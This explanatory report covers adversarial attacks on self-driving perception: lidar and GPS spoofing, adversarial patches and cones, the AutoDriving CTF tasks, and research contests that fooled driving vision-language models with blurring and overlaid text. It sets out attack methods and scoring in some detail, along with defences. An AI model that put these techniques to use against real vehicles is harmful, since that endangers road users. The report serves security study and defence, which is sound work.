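The usual argument for fitting two kinds of sensor assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one cone in ten. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same cone only one time in a hundred. An object designed to defeat both makes the misses coincide, so the second sensor adds almost no protection. Combining the sensors works better against a printed coat, which affects only the camera.

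In a simulator, Cao and colleagues put the altered cone in front of a car running Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving software. The car hit the cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. They also printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove a real lidar past it. The lidar's detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. The only physical test with both sensors used a miniature cone, which both detectors missed at 18 of 20 positions. At full scale, those positions would be only about 3 metres from the car.

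Cao and colleagues didn't drive a real self-driving car at the cone. They assumed the attacker had full white-box access, and they didn't test systems in which a neural network merges the camera and lidar data. If a car had a third kind of sensor, such as radar, the attacker would have to fool that too.

They also shifted the points at random by a similar amount, and the detectors missed the resulting cone in 8 per cent of scenes. Traffic damages cones in other ways, so this isn't an estimate of how often detectors would miss damaged cones on real roads, but it suggests that developers should include some in their tests.

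### False signals

Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it records as real. With a lidar, the false signal is laser light that the sensor records as an echo of its own pulses. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that spoofing is hard for a car to detect because the attacker never touches the sensor or tampers with its data afterwards. The light reaches the sensor as a genuine echo would.

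Depending on where they appear, the false points can make a car detect an obstacle on an empty road, miss a real one or place it at the wrong distance. Cameras can be deceived in a similar way. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a projector made a car's camera record false traffic signs.

Lidar spoofing needs special equipment and usually works on only one vehicle at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues based a defence on the second limit in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023). Nearby cars share their lidar scans, and an obstacle that appears in one car's scan but not in its neighbours' is probably false. In simulation, the method identified every type of attack they tried, but on a real road it needs other suitably equipped cars close by.

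The 2025 *SoK* survey that follows errors through to the vehicle's motion describes how a spoofed lidar could miss an object and cause a crash. For this to cause a crash, the lidar's data must outweigh the other sensors' data when the car combines them, and the lidar must keep missing the object, with few gaps, while the object is close.

Other spoofing attacks mislead the car about its own position. A car can then detect every pedestrian correctly and still steer out of its lane, because its software has misplaced it on the map. False GPS signals can cause this error even when the car checks GPS against other sensors. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), the most effective attacks on a system that made such checks led the car off the road or into the wrong lane more than 90 per cent of the time on each of six routes. Attacks planned to last at least two minutes succeeded in less than 30 seconds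 on average.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) extended this to cars that find their position by matching lidar scans to a map. The paper reports no known earlier attack that had succeeded against such a system in a moving vehicle. Its attack uses a roadside device and aims to push the vehicle out of its lane. It assumes that the vehicle follows a fixed route known to the attacker, as an autonomous bus might, and finds its position by lidar alone, with no GPS or motion sensors as a check.

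## How do hacking contests for self-driving software work?

In the AutoDriving CTF, a capture-the-flag contest that began in 2020, players attack a simulated car from their own computers. The tasks include attacks that researchers had already tried, using altered signs, road patches and false GPS signals. To score in most of the simulator tasks, players have to make the car crash or break a traffic rule, not just fool its detector.

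### From pictures to driving

Earlier contests covered only the detector or something simpler. In 2018 the security company KEEN ran a contest on image recognition as part of GeekPwn, its series of hacking events. According to a TechNode article that GeekPwn sponsored, the contest had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The Adversarial Vision Challenge had similar tracks that year.

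Nearly a hundred teams competed online for about $100,000, according to GeekPwn (2018). One team, ysharma1126, won both attack tracks, came third in defence and received $38,000.

GeekPwn also held live rounds. KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) reports that six teams attacked each other's models in August 2018 at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, and that a team from Tsinghua University won. At the Shanghai final in October, Wu Yuxin of Facebook and Xie Cihang of Johns Hopkins University won by making Amazon's celebrity recogniser mistake the host for Arnold Schwarzenegger.

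None of these rounds involved driving. The closest thing at the Las Vegas event was a talk by researchers from Baidu, the maker of Apollo. *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars* (Xu, Jia and Zhong, 2018) presented a way to make objects in front of a self-driving car vanish from its software's view. Two years later, Baidu's security division hosted the first AutoDriving CTF, and its best-documented task also involved making something vanish from the software's view.

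### Making a truck disappear

The task recalls real crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle such as a white truck. The organisers' 2021 proposal, which DEF CON's founder posted under his forum name (Dark Tangent, in *AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*), and a later workshop paper by the organisers, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PASS*, explain how it works:

1. The player makes an image and uploads it. Players can draw it by hand, use a photo editor or compute it.
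2. The organisers' server puts the image on the side of a white truck that blocks a simulated road.
3. The simulated car drives towards the truck, using a detector and a tracker that bridges occasional misses.
4. If the software registers the truck in time, the car stops and the player scores nothing. The player scores if the car hits the truck.
5. The server returns the result with a video of the drive.

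Hu and colleagues show three entries from the 2020 contest. The first, a simple drawing, didn't even fool the detector. The second fooled the detector more than 60 per cent of the time, but the tracker kept following the truck and the car didn't hit it. The third was one of only a few entries that kept the truck hidden over a long run of frames and made the car crash into it.

A rough calculation shows why 60 per cent wasn't enough. If the tracker keeps an object for ten frames after the last detection, as in the earlier example, the patch must cause eleven misses in a row to remove the truck. If each frame is independent, a patch that works in 60 per cent of frames has a probability of 0.6¹¹, or about 1 in 275, of hiding the truck in any given run of eleven. At 90 per cent, the probability is nearly 1 in 3. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so a 60 per cent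 patch would probably do better than this, but its chance of removing the truck would still be much lower than 60 per cent.

### Painted roads, false positions and bad traffic

In the road-graffiti task, the player uploads a patch for a marked area of a simulated road and succeeds if the car leaves its lane. The patch has to keep steering the car in the same direction, as the dirty-looking patch of 2020 did. The organisers could make the task harder by requiring the patch to work in more frames or by hiding the model's inner workings.

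*Team Cacti places fifth at Baidu Autodriving Capture the Flag competition* (Capozziello, 2021) mentions solutions to the graffiti task ranging from redrawing the lane lines to computing a patch. Redrawn lines might also mislead a human driver, so such an entry is poor evidence of a weakness specific to machines. The birds-and-bicycles contest used human judges to exclude such cases, but the description of the graffiti task doesn't mention a similar check.

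In "CrashMe, On Road!", the player controls the other vehicles, without interfering with the self-driving car's sensors, and tries to make the car mispredict where they are going and react by hitting another vehicle or the kerb. The player's vehicles may not follow a path that collides with the car directly, so a player can't win by ramming it. This rule excludes the most obvious of the unavoidable collisions that were a problem for Templeton's proposed test, in which a sceptic on a track tries to hit robot cars.

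For the GPS task, the player sends the simulated car a series of false positions and tries to steer it out of its lane. Each false position must lie within a set distance of the true one. In the hardest version, the car also uses lidar and motion sensors to locate itself, and the player has to mislead it by falsifying only the GPS positions. *Drift with Devil* had shown in 2020 that this was possible.

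In forensics tasks, players take the defending side. In one, they receive lidar recordings from just before an incident and have to identify the frames that an attacker tampered with. In the easiest version, a tampered frame is missing all its points. In harder ones, the attacker has shifted the whole cloud of points or mixed false points with the real ones. In other forensics tasks, players receive the logs of a failed drive and have to find the software defect that caused it.

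A few tasks are ordinary hacking in a driving setting. For example, the organisers might write a deliberately flawed program that reads GPS data. The player exploits the flaw to read a secret file, the "flag" that gives this kind of contest its name.

### A real car in front of a screen

The organisers also planned to use real vehicles. They would fix a car on a rack and put a monitor in front of its windscreen camera. The monitor would show a road containing the player's patch or sign, and the car's own software would respond to it.

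A car on a rack can't leave its lane, so to score the lane task, the organisers planned to intercept openpilot's steering commands and feed them into a mathematical model of the car's motion. The model would calculate how far the car would have moved sideways. They couldn't read the logs of a closed commercial system, so they would judge the attack from what the dashboard displayed.

Testing on a rack in front of a monitor is a sensible compromise. Hu and colleagues estimate that a full self-driving test vehicle costs about $250,000, and real driving also needs a track and carries a risk of injury. The rack uses the real camera and software without any danger. But it suits only systems that rely on cameras, because a lidar or radar would measure the distance to the monitor. Judging by the dashboard also reveals less than reading the steering commands, since a car may display an obstacle and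 still fail to brake for it.

Because of the pandemic, the organisers relied mainly on simulators in 2021. They announced the rack again for 2022 in *Auto Driving CTF*, a forum post by number6, but don't seem to have published any results from it.

### From Baidu to DEF CON

The first contest took place on 26 September 2020 and lasted 24 hours. Twenty-four teams took part, and a team from the University of California, Irvine, won after taking the lead in the final hour, as Murray reported for the university. The contest moved to DEF CON in August 2021, where Baidu's contest programme and UC Irvine sponsored it. DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF Contest* lists a 24-hour event at Bally's, a Las Vegas hotel, but the competition itself took place online because of the pandemic. More than 100 teams entered and 93 achieved a valid score, according to number6.

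The 2022 edition added junctions. In one task, players designed a pattern to cover the face of a stop sign so that the car wouldn't stop. The car again had a tracker, so hiding the sign in only a few frames didn't work. The organisers also planned a steering wheel at the venue so that visitors could drive against the self-driving car.

DEF CON's undated notice, *AutoDriving CTF contest*, announces an edition online and in person, probably the 2023 one. For 2024, DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF* added jaywalkers and double-parked vehicles, in situations drawn from real driving logs. Players could also write route planners for dangerous manoeuvres that human drivers find difficult.

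No later edition is known, though the contest may not have ended. DEF CON's other car contest, the Car Hacking Village CTF, ran in 2025 and 2026, but its known tasks were of a different kind. Red Balloon Security's *Hacking Randomized Linux Kernel Images* describes three of the 2025 challenges, which players solved by taking apart firmware, the software built into a device. The security company AUTOCRYPT says it finished first among 83 teams in August 2026.

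### Did the contest meet its aims?

Dark Tangent's post gives the AutoDriving CTF three aims:

- to demonstrate the security risks of poorly designed driving systems, so that security professionals become more aware of them and develop defences
- to let players learn attack and defence in a controlled, repeatable setting where they can see the effects
- to build a set of vulnerable driving components that researchers can use to study attacks and test defences.

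By 2024 the organisers had reworded the first aim, replacing a reference to poor design with one to the security implications of design decisions. Neither version includes measuring how easily people can fool cars sold to the public.

There is fairly good, though anecdotal, evidence that players learned something. A team of graduate students from the University at Buffalo practised on the 2020 tasks, then came fifth overall and first among American teams in 2021. Its leader, Nishant Vishwamitra, told Capozziello that such contests teach skills that apply to any area of cybersecurity research. One student in the laboratory had started a research project that came directly from the contest.

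The Irvine team, which won the first contest, had less to learn because it included Takami Sato and Junjie Shen, two of the researchers who designed the dirty-looking road patch. Their supervisor, Qi Alfred Chen, credited the win mainly to his group having been among the first in the security community to study self-driving systems. Shen called the tasks fun and said they represented real problems. Both men later co-wrote the workshop paper with the contest's organisers at Baidu.

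Given that history, the AutoDriving CTF may not reliably show what ordinary people would think of trying. The winners were specialists, although the organisers say that most tasks need no knowledge of driving software or machine learning. A beginner could submit a drawing, but the only drawing shown from 2020 failed.

For the third aim, the organisers built a simulation platform with interchangeable parts, so that researchers can test the same attack on different detectors, trackers and planners. By 2022 it covered 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios. The organisers promised to release the full platform.

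The organisers seem to have published no systematic findings from the contest. The workshop paper shows a few entries as examples but doesn't report how many teams attempted the truck task, how many solved it or how well each patch did against the detector. Accounts of the later editions don't provide this information either, and even the overall winners of the DEF CON editions are hard to identify.

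The server had to run each entry to score it, so with little extra work the organisers could have produced a table of every truck patch, listing the share of frames in which it fooled the detector and whether the car crashed. Such a table would show how high that share has to be before a crash becomes likely.

### A million dollars for other faults

Far more money goes to people who break into a car's computers. Contestants at Pwn2Own Automotive, held in Tokyo in January 2026, earned $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown software flaws, or about $14,000 per flaw (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). The top-scoring team, Fuzzware.io, won $215,500.

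Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025) lists Tesla electronics, entertainment systems, operating systems and chargers among the contest's targets. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the contest. On the last day, every successful entry that Childs lists was against a charger or an entertainment system. One team exploited a timing flaw in a fast charger, installed a playable copy of the video game Doom on it and won $20,000.

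The largest prizes were for Tesla's Autopilot, at $200,000 to $500,000 plus a car. Under the rules of the Zero Day Initiative, a successful entry has to use a flaw to make the target run instructions of the contestant's choosing. The rules never mention perception, but a coat that Autopilot couldn't detect almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because a Tesla that failed to detect a pedestrian wearing it would still be running Tesla's own instructions. Contestants also attacked the car's electronics on a bench, so they couldn't have demonstrated the coat on a road.

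Software flaws suit a contest well. The organisers can check whether the contestant's code ran, and the winner has to give them the working attack and a written explanation, which they pass to the manufacturer. The published plans for the AutoDriving CTF included no comparable arrangement, and a patch that fooled its simulated car wouldn't necessarily reveal a fault in any car on sale.

Pwn2Own's scoring would work poorly for attacks on machine vision. A contestant gets three attempts of up to ten minutes each, and one success is enough. That is reasonable for software flaws, because an attack that works once will usually work again. But a coat that hid its wearer on three approaches in ten would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), and so of winning the same prize as a coat that worked every time.

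## What have research contests on driving models found?

Researchers also hold contests that test models on altered pictures, with no driving, even in a simulator. Entrants upload the pictures, and the organisers run the same models on every entry and rank the entries with a formula. The 2026 contest at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, tested vision-language models for driving, which answer questions about a road scene in words. The models' answers averaged about 63 out of 100 for correctness with the original pictures and below 24 with the winning team's altered ones.

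Earlier contests had simpler targets, starting with ordinary detectors.

### From detectors to questions

In 2020 the Chinese technology company Alibaba and Tsinghua University challenged entrants to make detectors miss every object in a photograph. Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020), in *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, report that 1,701 teams took part and that their own team won. The organisers supplied about 1,000 everyday photographs, each 500 pixels square. Entrants could change at most 2 per cent of the pixels, or 5,000, in no more than ten patches. The organisers ran each altered photograph through four detectors, and for each detector it earned this many points:

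(1 − boxes after ÷ boxes before) × (2 − pixels changed ÷ 5,000)

For example, if a detector found five objects in the original photograph and one in the altered version, and the team had changed 2,500 pixels, the team earned 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points for that photograph. The formula only counted boxes, so a team that hid a person but caused a false box elsewhere gained nothing.

The pixel limit affected entrants' designs. Liu and colleagues joined the most influential pixels with thin lines. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, Bao, who came fourth, describes drawing thin crosses over the centres of objects. Bao noted that square patches are easier to make in the real world but waste pixels. The rules therefore gave entrants a reason to avoid patches that someone could print and wear.

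Entrants could study two of the detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, but the organisers hid the other two. Bao's entry scored 2,784 out of 4,000 (70 per cent) on the known pair and 356 out of 4,000 (9 per cent) on the hidden pair. Bao still calls the transfer to the hidden pair considerable, because the method included nothing designed to achieve it. Designing against more than one detector helped, as it did with clothing. Liu and colleagues scored a total of about 2,500 or 2,600 out of 8,000 when they designed their changes against one detector, and about 3,560 when they used both. Their winning score was 3,761.

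These photographs weren't chosen as road scenes. *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) announced two contests for CVPR 2021, both about classifying pictures. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2022 Chinese competition with a separate track for driving, alongside tracks for deepfakes and face recognition.

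The *Safebench Challenge*, held for CVPR 2023, covered planning as well as vision. In one track, entrants designed textures for objects such as stop signs and pedestrians to fool public detectors, and in another they built a detector to withstand such textures. In the other two tracks, entrants created dangerous traffic situations or built a planner to handle them safely.

According to SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks*, the organisers averaged a detector's accuracy over ten minimum overlaps between the predicted and true boxes, from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95 the fit has to be almost perfect, so a texture could score well by making the boxes fit less closely, without hiding anybody. In the planning defence track, the cars had perfect knowledge of their surroundings, so the contest didn't test whether a fooled detector would cause a planner to crash. The organisers don't seem to have published any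 results.

In 2024 the contest at CVPR switched its target from detectors to models that answer questions about pictures. According to CVPR, the contest's organisers were worried about textures and camouflage that could disturb a vehicle's perception, planning and control. But entrants altered digital pictures from the CARLA driving simulator, 461 in the first phase and 100 in the second. The questions were about the colour, type and number of objects in the pictures.

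*PG-Attack* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry and the scoring. Each picture's score was its attack success rate multiplied by (0.5 + 0.5 × similarity), where similarity measured how closely the altered picture matched the original in brightness, contrast and structure. An attack that worked 80 per cent of the time with a similarity of 0.9 scored 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. An entrant who always fooled the models could still get half marks with pictures that no longer resembled the originals.

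Fu and colleagues first used a detector to find the important objects in the picture and changed pixels only there. They then wrote misleading text across the picture, choosing words to suit the question. In their tests, six pieces of text worked better than five or seven, and Times New Roman worked better than Arial. These details are probably quirks of the models they used. The models they report fooling, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, were general-purpose and are now well out of date.

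*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) describes a contest on jailbreaks that make a model produce harmful output. Several of the researchers behind the next driving contest ran it in 2025.

### Six cameras and a list of questions

The 2026 contest was part of AdvML@CV (2026), the sixth in a series of workshops on attacks against computer vision. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the contest's rules and results.

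Each phase had 200 road scenes and about 1,600 questions, or about eight per scene. A scene consisted of six pictures, taken at the same moment by cameras facing in different directions, and a file of questions with reference answers. Topics included which objects are important, whether something is moving, whether a collision is likely and what the car should do next. Entrants could alter all six pictures and add text to the end of a question but couldn't change the question itself.

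In Phase I, from 27 March to 20 April, the organisers tested every entry on DriveLM-Agent, a model that entrants knew about. The best 21 teams that met the entry rules went on to Phase II, from 27 April to 16 May, which used 200 new scenes and two models, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. Dolphins was also made for driving, and the organisers kept it secret during the contest. Each team's Phase II score was the average of its scores on the two models.

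It isn't clear how many teams entered. The organisers say 54, but the winning team says 85 in the same report. Perhaps 85 teams registered and 54 submitted something.

### How the scoring worked

For each question, a team earned

(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99ⁿ

where *n* is the number of characters in the added text. A language model compared the driving model's answer with the reference answer and gave it a correctness score from 0 to 100. The image similarity, from 0 to 1, compared a network's internal descriptions of the original and altered pictures, averaged over the six cameras. The organisers averaged the result over the questions in each scene, then over the scenes.

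Suppose a team's changes bring the correctness of an answer down to 30, with an image similarity of 0.93 and five added characters. The team earns

70 × 0.93 × 0.99⁵ = 61.9

With 40 added characters and the same answer, it would score only 43.6. Even if those characters reduced the correctness to zero, it would score 62.2, hardly better than the short version. Teams therefore had a strong reason to attack the pictures rather than the questions, and most of the leading teams did.

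All questions in a scene counted equally, so a wrong answer about whether a distant car is parked earned as many points as one denying the risk of a collision, if the language model gave both the same mark. The final score measures how wrong the answers were overall, but not how dangerous the mistakes would be.

### The results of the two phases

The best score was 56.81 in Phase I and 76.63 in Phase II, and the teams' rankings changed considerably between the two phases. This table covers the five teams whose methods the organisers examined in detail.

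| Team | Main method in Phase II | Phase I score | Phase I rank | Phase II score | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | Blurred objects and meaningless text on every picture | 52.02 | 5 | 76.63 | 1 |
| team_tong | Slight changes to all pixels, with very short added text | 40.87 | 18 | 75.93 | 2 |
| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | Pixel changes aimed at the most important objects and questions | 53.92 | 4 | 71.19 | 3 |
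| JNU_AdvML | Pixel changes that disturb signals inside the model | 56.13 | 3 | 69.26 | 4 |
| team_hymeng | Short phrases about objects and hazards on every picture | 56.81 | 1 | 60.63 | 5 |

The organisers disqualified the team with the third-best score in Phase II, 72.32, and the seventh-placed team for not submitting technical reports. The 0.70-point gap between the top two teams is too small to mean much because, according to the organisers, the same entry can score slightly differently each time they run it.

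The score rose from 56.81 to 76.63, but the scenes were new, half of the score came from a different model, and the teams had changed their methods. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the attacks became 20 points better or that the hidden model was easier to fool.

The score for unaltered pictures may also have differed between the phases. In Phase II, team_hymeng submitted unaltered pictures and scored 36.71, because the models' answers were often wrong even without an attack. With a similarity of 1 and no added text, that score implies an average correctness of about 63. The winning team's 76.63 implies an average of at most 23.4, since the other two factors can only lower a score. The six lowest entries in the published top 20 were within two points of 36.71, so they gained little or nothing over unaltered pictures. Nobody seems to have published a score for unaltered pictures in Phase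 I, so it's impossible to say how much the leading attacks gained there.

team_tong's scores suggest that the change of test did matter. In what seems to be its first Phase II entry, the team used almost the same method as in Phase I, with half as many rounds of optimisation, and its score rose from 40.87 to 45.90.

The change of phase also makes it harder to tell from the teams' accounts what worked. WZBC_AbeLiuXL credits its largest gain, 8.34 points, to a new way of choosing which questions to attack. But its score just before that gain, 53.92, was also its final score in Phase I. The next score was probably from Phase II, in which case part of the gain came from the new scenes and the second model.

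### Writing nonsense on the pictures

MR-CAS won without looking inside either model. For each scene it followed these steps:

1. It gave a language model each question and its answer, and asked which object mattered, which camera it was in and roughly where.
2. It blurred that part of the picture.
3. It wrote three lines of nine meaningless letters, digits and symbols across all six pictures, in yellow with a thin black outline. In dark scenes it made the text fainter if necessary, because bright text would have lowered the similarity too much.
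4. It improved the characters with a genetic algorithm. The software began with 32 candidates and tested them on a substitute model. It kept the best four, made new candidates by combining and randomly altering the better ones, and repeated this for 12 rounds.

The team tested the parts of this method on its substitute model. A lower correctness is better for the attacker.

| Change to the pictures | Correctness | Image similarity | Local score |
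|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 74.5 | 0.998 | 25.4 |
| Text only | 64.7 | 0.930 | 32.8 |
| Blur with meaningful words | 64.4 | 0.924 | 32.9 |
| Blur with random characters | 58.3 | 0.926 | 38.6 |
| Blur with optimised characters | 54.4 | 0.925 | 42.2 |

These local scores are much lower than the official 76.63, partly because their baseline is lower. The team used the substitute model's own answers to the unaltered pictures as the reference answers, so unaltered pictures would score about zero locally, compared with 36.71 in the contest.

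Random characters beat real words by almost six points, and the team concludes that the text works by distracting the model, not through its meaning. This is a reasonable reading of its own test, but team_hymeng's results suggest that meaning does matter, because its score varied by 16 points with the kind of phrase used. That team wrote six short English phrases on every picture, choosing them with a language model that had read the scene's questions and answers. A mixture of phrases about objects, behaviour and risk scored 60.63 in the contest. Phrases about behaviour and risk alone scored 53.38, and phrases that only named objects scored 44.62.

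The two teams used different models and layouts, and MR-CAS doesn't list the real words it tried, so it may have chosen poor ones. It seems safest to conclude that text on the pictures disturbs these models whether or not it means anything, and that careful selection makes both real words and nonsense more effective. Only one team's test, with one substitute model, supports the claim that nonsense generally works better than real words.

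team_hymeng needed a fair amount of text. Its letters were only 12 pixels high, but the boxes around the phrases covered nearly 8 per cent of each picture on average, and anyone looking at the pictures would notice the text immediately. The rules allowed changes this obvious because the contest used a network to measure similarity.

### The whole scene or a single object?

team_tong changed every pixel slightly, by up to an eighth of its brightness range. In a local test on 20 scenes, this scored 65.7. When the team restricted the changes to boxes around the important objects, the score fell to 47.5, or to 50.2 with weaker changes. The team's explanation is that the model draws on the whole scene, not just the objects in a question.

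The side cameras mattered too. When team_hymeng limited the number of phrases on the four side cameras, its score fell from 59.3 to 41.2, not far above the 36.7 for doing nothing. Putting phrases next to the objects they referred to made no clear difference. Each of these scores comes from a single submission, so the large drop is more convincing than any small difference. Neither team compared an attack on one camera with the same attack on all six.

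In 2024, by contrast, Fu and colleagues won by changing pixels only on the important objects, apart from the text. The questions that year were about the colour, type and number of objects, so the evidence for an answer was mostly in the objects themselves. The contest's similarity measure also favoured leaving the background alone. In 2026, many questions were about the whole scene, and a model could use other cameras to answer them.

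This suggests that a patterned coat would have a limited effect on most of such a model's answers, because it covers one person who appears in one or two of the cameras. It might still change the answer to the only question that matters to the wearer, whether somebody is crossing the road, but that would barely affect an average over eight questions.

### When a better attack scores worse

team_tong developed its attack on its own computers, with a copy of the known model, before submitting it. Its optimisation gave each type of question a weight, so that the team could concentrate on the types with the most to gain. Three versions show how far a local score can differ from the official one:

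| Version | Local score | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| Heaviest weight on questions about the car's own next action | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Final version, with more balanced weights | 86.6 | 75.9 |

The second version was 18.5 points better than the first on the team's computers but almost 9 points worse in the contest. The team says it had tuned the attack so closely to the known model that the attack no longer worked on the hidden one.

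That may be right, but the table doesn't prove it. The final version had an even higher local score and did best in the contest. The local scoring also seems to have judged answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer, which gives an attacker nearly full marks for a short wrong answer. The official judge, a language model, gave such answers less credit. An attack that produced many short wrong answers could therefore lose points on both models even if it transferred successfully.

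The official score averages the results from the two models, so a team couldn't see which one caused a drop. The organisers must have had separate scores to calculate the average, and publishing them would show which model was responsible. They suggest that future contests report the parts of the score separately. Bao's 2020 result remains the clearer evidence that attacks work less well on hidden models, because it gives separate points for the known and hidden detectors.

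### Why adding text to the questions hardly helped

team_tong was the only one of the five teams to rely on added text, and it kept it very short. It added "None." to questions about which objects were present, for example, and "Go." to questions about which actions were safe. In its local test, removing all of this text lowered the score by less than a point. team_hymeng tried adding text without altering the pictures and scored 37.84, barely more than for doing nothing.

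The two kinds of attack can also interfere with each other. team_tong added "Stop." to questions about how an object was moving, and changed the pictures to make the model begin its answer with "Stationary". The model writes its answers piece by piece, and "Stop." made it more likely to begin with a different piece from the one the pictures were meant to produce, even though the two words mean roughly the same to a person. When the team removed "Stop.", the correctness score for those answers fell from 9.5 to 3.6.

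### Digital pictures and no moving car

The entrants changed image files after the cameras had recorded the scene. An attacker would have to break into a real car's computers to do this, and would then have easier ways to cause a crash. The result would matter more for road safety if objects in the street could produce the same effect, but the contest didn't test that.

Text on a real object would behave differently from text added to a picture file. MR-CAS wrote its characters at the same positions in all six pictures. Words on a lorry would appear in one or two cameras, grow as the car approached and slide across the picture as it passed. Several teams made sure their changes survived the compression used to save the pictures, but none of them reports printing anything. team_hymeng acknowledges that its visible text isn't a complete model of a physical attack.

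Entrants also had the reference answers, and two of the leading teams used them to decide what to blur or write. Someone preparing to attack a car on the road could guess many of the answers but wouldn't know the exact questions the car's software would use.

The models only answered questions about single moments. No planner used the answers, and the models saw no later pictures that might have let them correct a mistake. If a model wrongly answers that there is no risk of collision, the effect on a car depends on whether the car's software uses that answer and whether another part of the system has already detected the danger. An average correctness of 63 on untouched pictures is also poor for anything meant to help drive a car, so the results from these two models are weak evidence about better ones. Zhang and colleagues propose that future contests use video or let the model's answers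 affect what happens next. They also want a track for defences, which the 2026 contest didn't have.

### One aggressive car

The *Adversarial Driving Scene Generation Challenge* tests driving plans instead of answers. Entrants take a recorded street scene and, without disguising anything, change the path of exactly one other vehicle so that a driving model plans a route that leads to a collision. The "CrashMe, On Road!" task in the AutoDriving CTF is similar.

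The vehicle has to stay on the road, avoid the other traffic and keep a minimum distance from the self-driving car. The published rules don't yet specify that distance. The organisers adjust the path so that a real vehicle could follow it, turn the scene into realistic video and show it to four end-to-end driving models. The entry that causes the highest average collision rate wins. No results seem to be public yet.

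The contest's reference paper, *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes software that searches for such paths automatically. The software generates a batch of paths that resemble human driving and simulates how the chosen vehicle would follow them. A path scores well if it brings the vehicle close to the self-driving car, and badly if it leaves the road or hits something. The software keeps the best paths, varies them slightly and repeats the process. It makes a video only from the final result, because producing the pictures is slow.

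The software also discards any scene in which the self-driving car could not have stayed safe by following the path that the human driver took in the original recording. This rules out the unavoidable collisions that were a problem for Templeton's track test. The check shows only that a safe path existed, not that a person would have coped, because the human driver never met the aggressive vehicle.

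Xu and colleagues tested four models on 156 of these scenes. The models receive camera pictures and plan the car's path for the next three seconds. A collision means the planned path runs into something. The table compares the aggressive scenes with ordinary ones that the researchers ran through the same video software, so the artificial look of the pictures can't explain the difference.

| Model | Ordinary scenes, average | Aggressive scenes, average | Aggressive scenes, 1 second ahead | Aggressive scenes, 3 seconds ahead |
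|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.32% | 3.95% | 0.80% | 6.96% |
| VAD | 0.37% | 7.05% | 4.46% | 9.08% |
| SparseDrive | 0.16% | 1.03% | 0.03% | 2.43% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.16% | 1.67% | 0.07% | 3.65% |

The average collision rate was about 7 to 19 times as high in the aggressive scenes. Many scenes that caused one model to fail also caused others to fail, so an entrant might do well without access to the model under test.

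In one scene, a vehicle in the right-hand lane was overtaking the self-driving car. UniAD wrongly expected the vehicle to turn right and didn't give way. Xu and colleagues suspect that vehicles in that lane usually turned right in the training data. If so, the camera images were good enough and the mistake was in the prediction. But vision errors and prediction errors are generally hard to separate in an end-to-end model, so a high collision rate doesn't show that the model's vision failed.

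The test was also open-loop, meaning that the video followed the recorded path whatever the model planned. Most of the planned collisions for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive were two or three seconds ahead, and a real car would make many new plans in that time and might avoid them. VAD's result is more worrying, because its plans led to a collision within one second in 4.46 per cent of cases. An open-loop test can also make a model look safer than it is, because a bad decision never puts the car in a worse position for the next one.

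In *Challenger*, a later version of the paper, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend using the method to check driving systems before companies put them on the road. For that, the model would have to control the simulated car, and the test would have to include lidar for cars that have it. The 2025 paper lists both as future work.

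## Does a fooled detector lead to a crash?

A fooled detector can lead to a crash, but only if the error lasts long enough and nothing later in the driving system corrects it. Researchers have tested this by attacking complete driving programs in simulators and the sign recognition in production cars. Most attacks that did well against a detector failed in these tests, but a few worked every time.

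### What stands between the detector and the brakes

The tracker is the first obstacle to an attack, as it was in the truck task of the AutoDriving CTF. Suppose the tracker deletes a pedestrian once the detector has missed her in ten frames in a row. If her coat hides her in 90 per cent of frames, independently, the detector has a 35 per cent chance of missing her in all of any given ten frames. The car in the earlier example has 43 frames in which to react. A run of ten misses is very likely to occur within them, but the car may already be braking by then.

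Some trackers keep objects for much longer. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, used recommended settings under which a tracker deletes an object only after 60 missed frames, or two seconds. If misses are independent, even an attack that works in 98 per cent of frames has only a 30 per cent chance of causing 60 in a row. Baidu's Apollo software deletes an object after six misses, and an attack that works in 90 per cent of frames would cause six in a row more than half the time.

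The tracker can also help the attacker. To avoid braking for false alarms, it adds a new object to its list only after several detections in a row, six in the settings that Jia and colleagues used and four in Apollo. If the coat hides the woman from the moment she comes into view, a detector that finds her in one frame out of ten will almost never find her in four frames in a row. Even if the detector found her in every third frame, the tracker wouldn't add her to its list, although it would keep her there if she was already on it.

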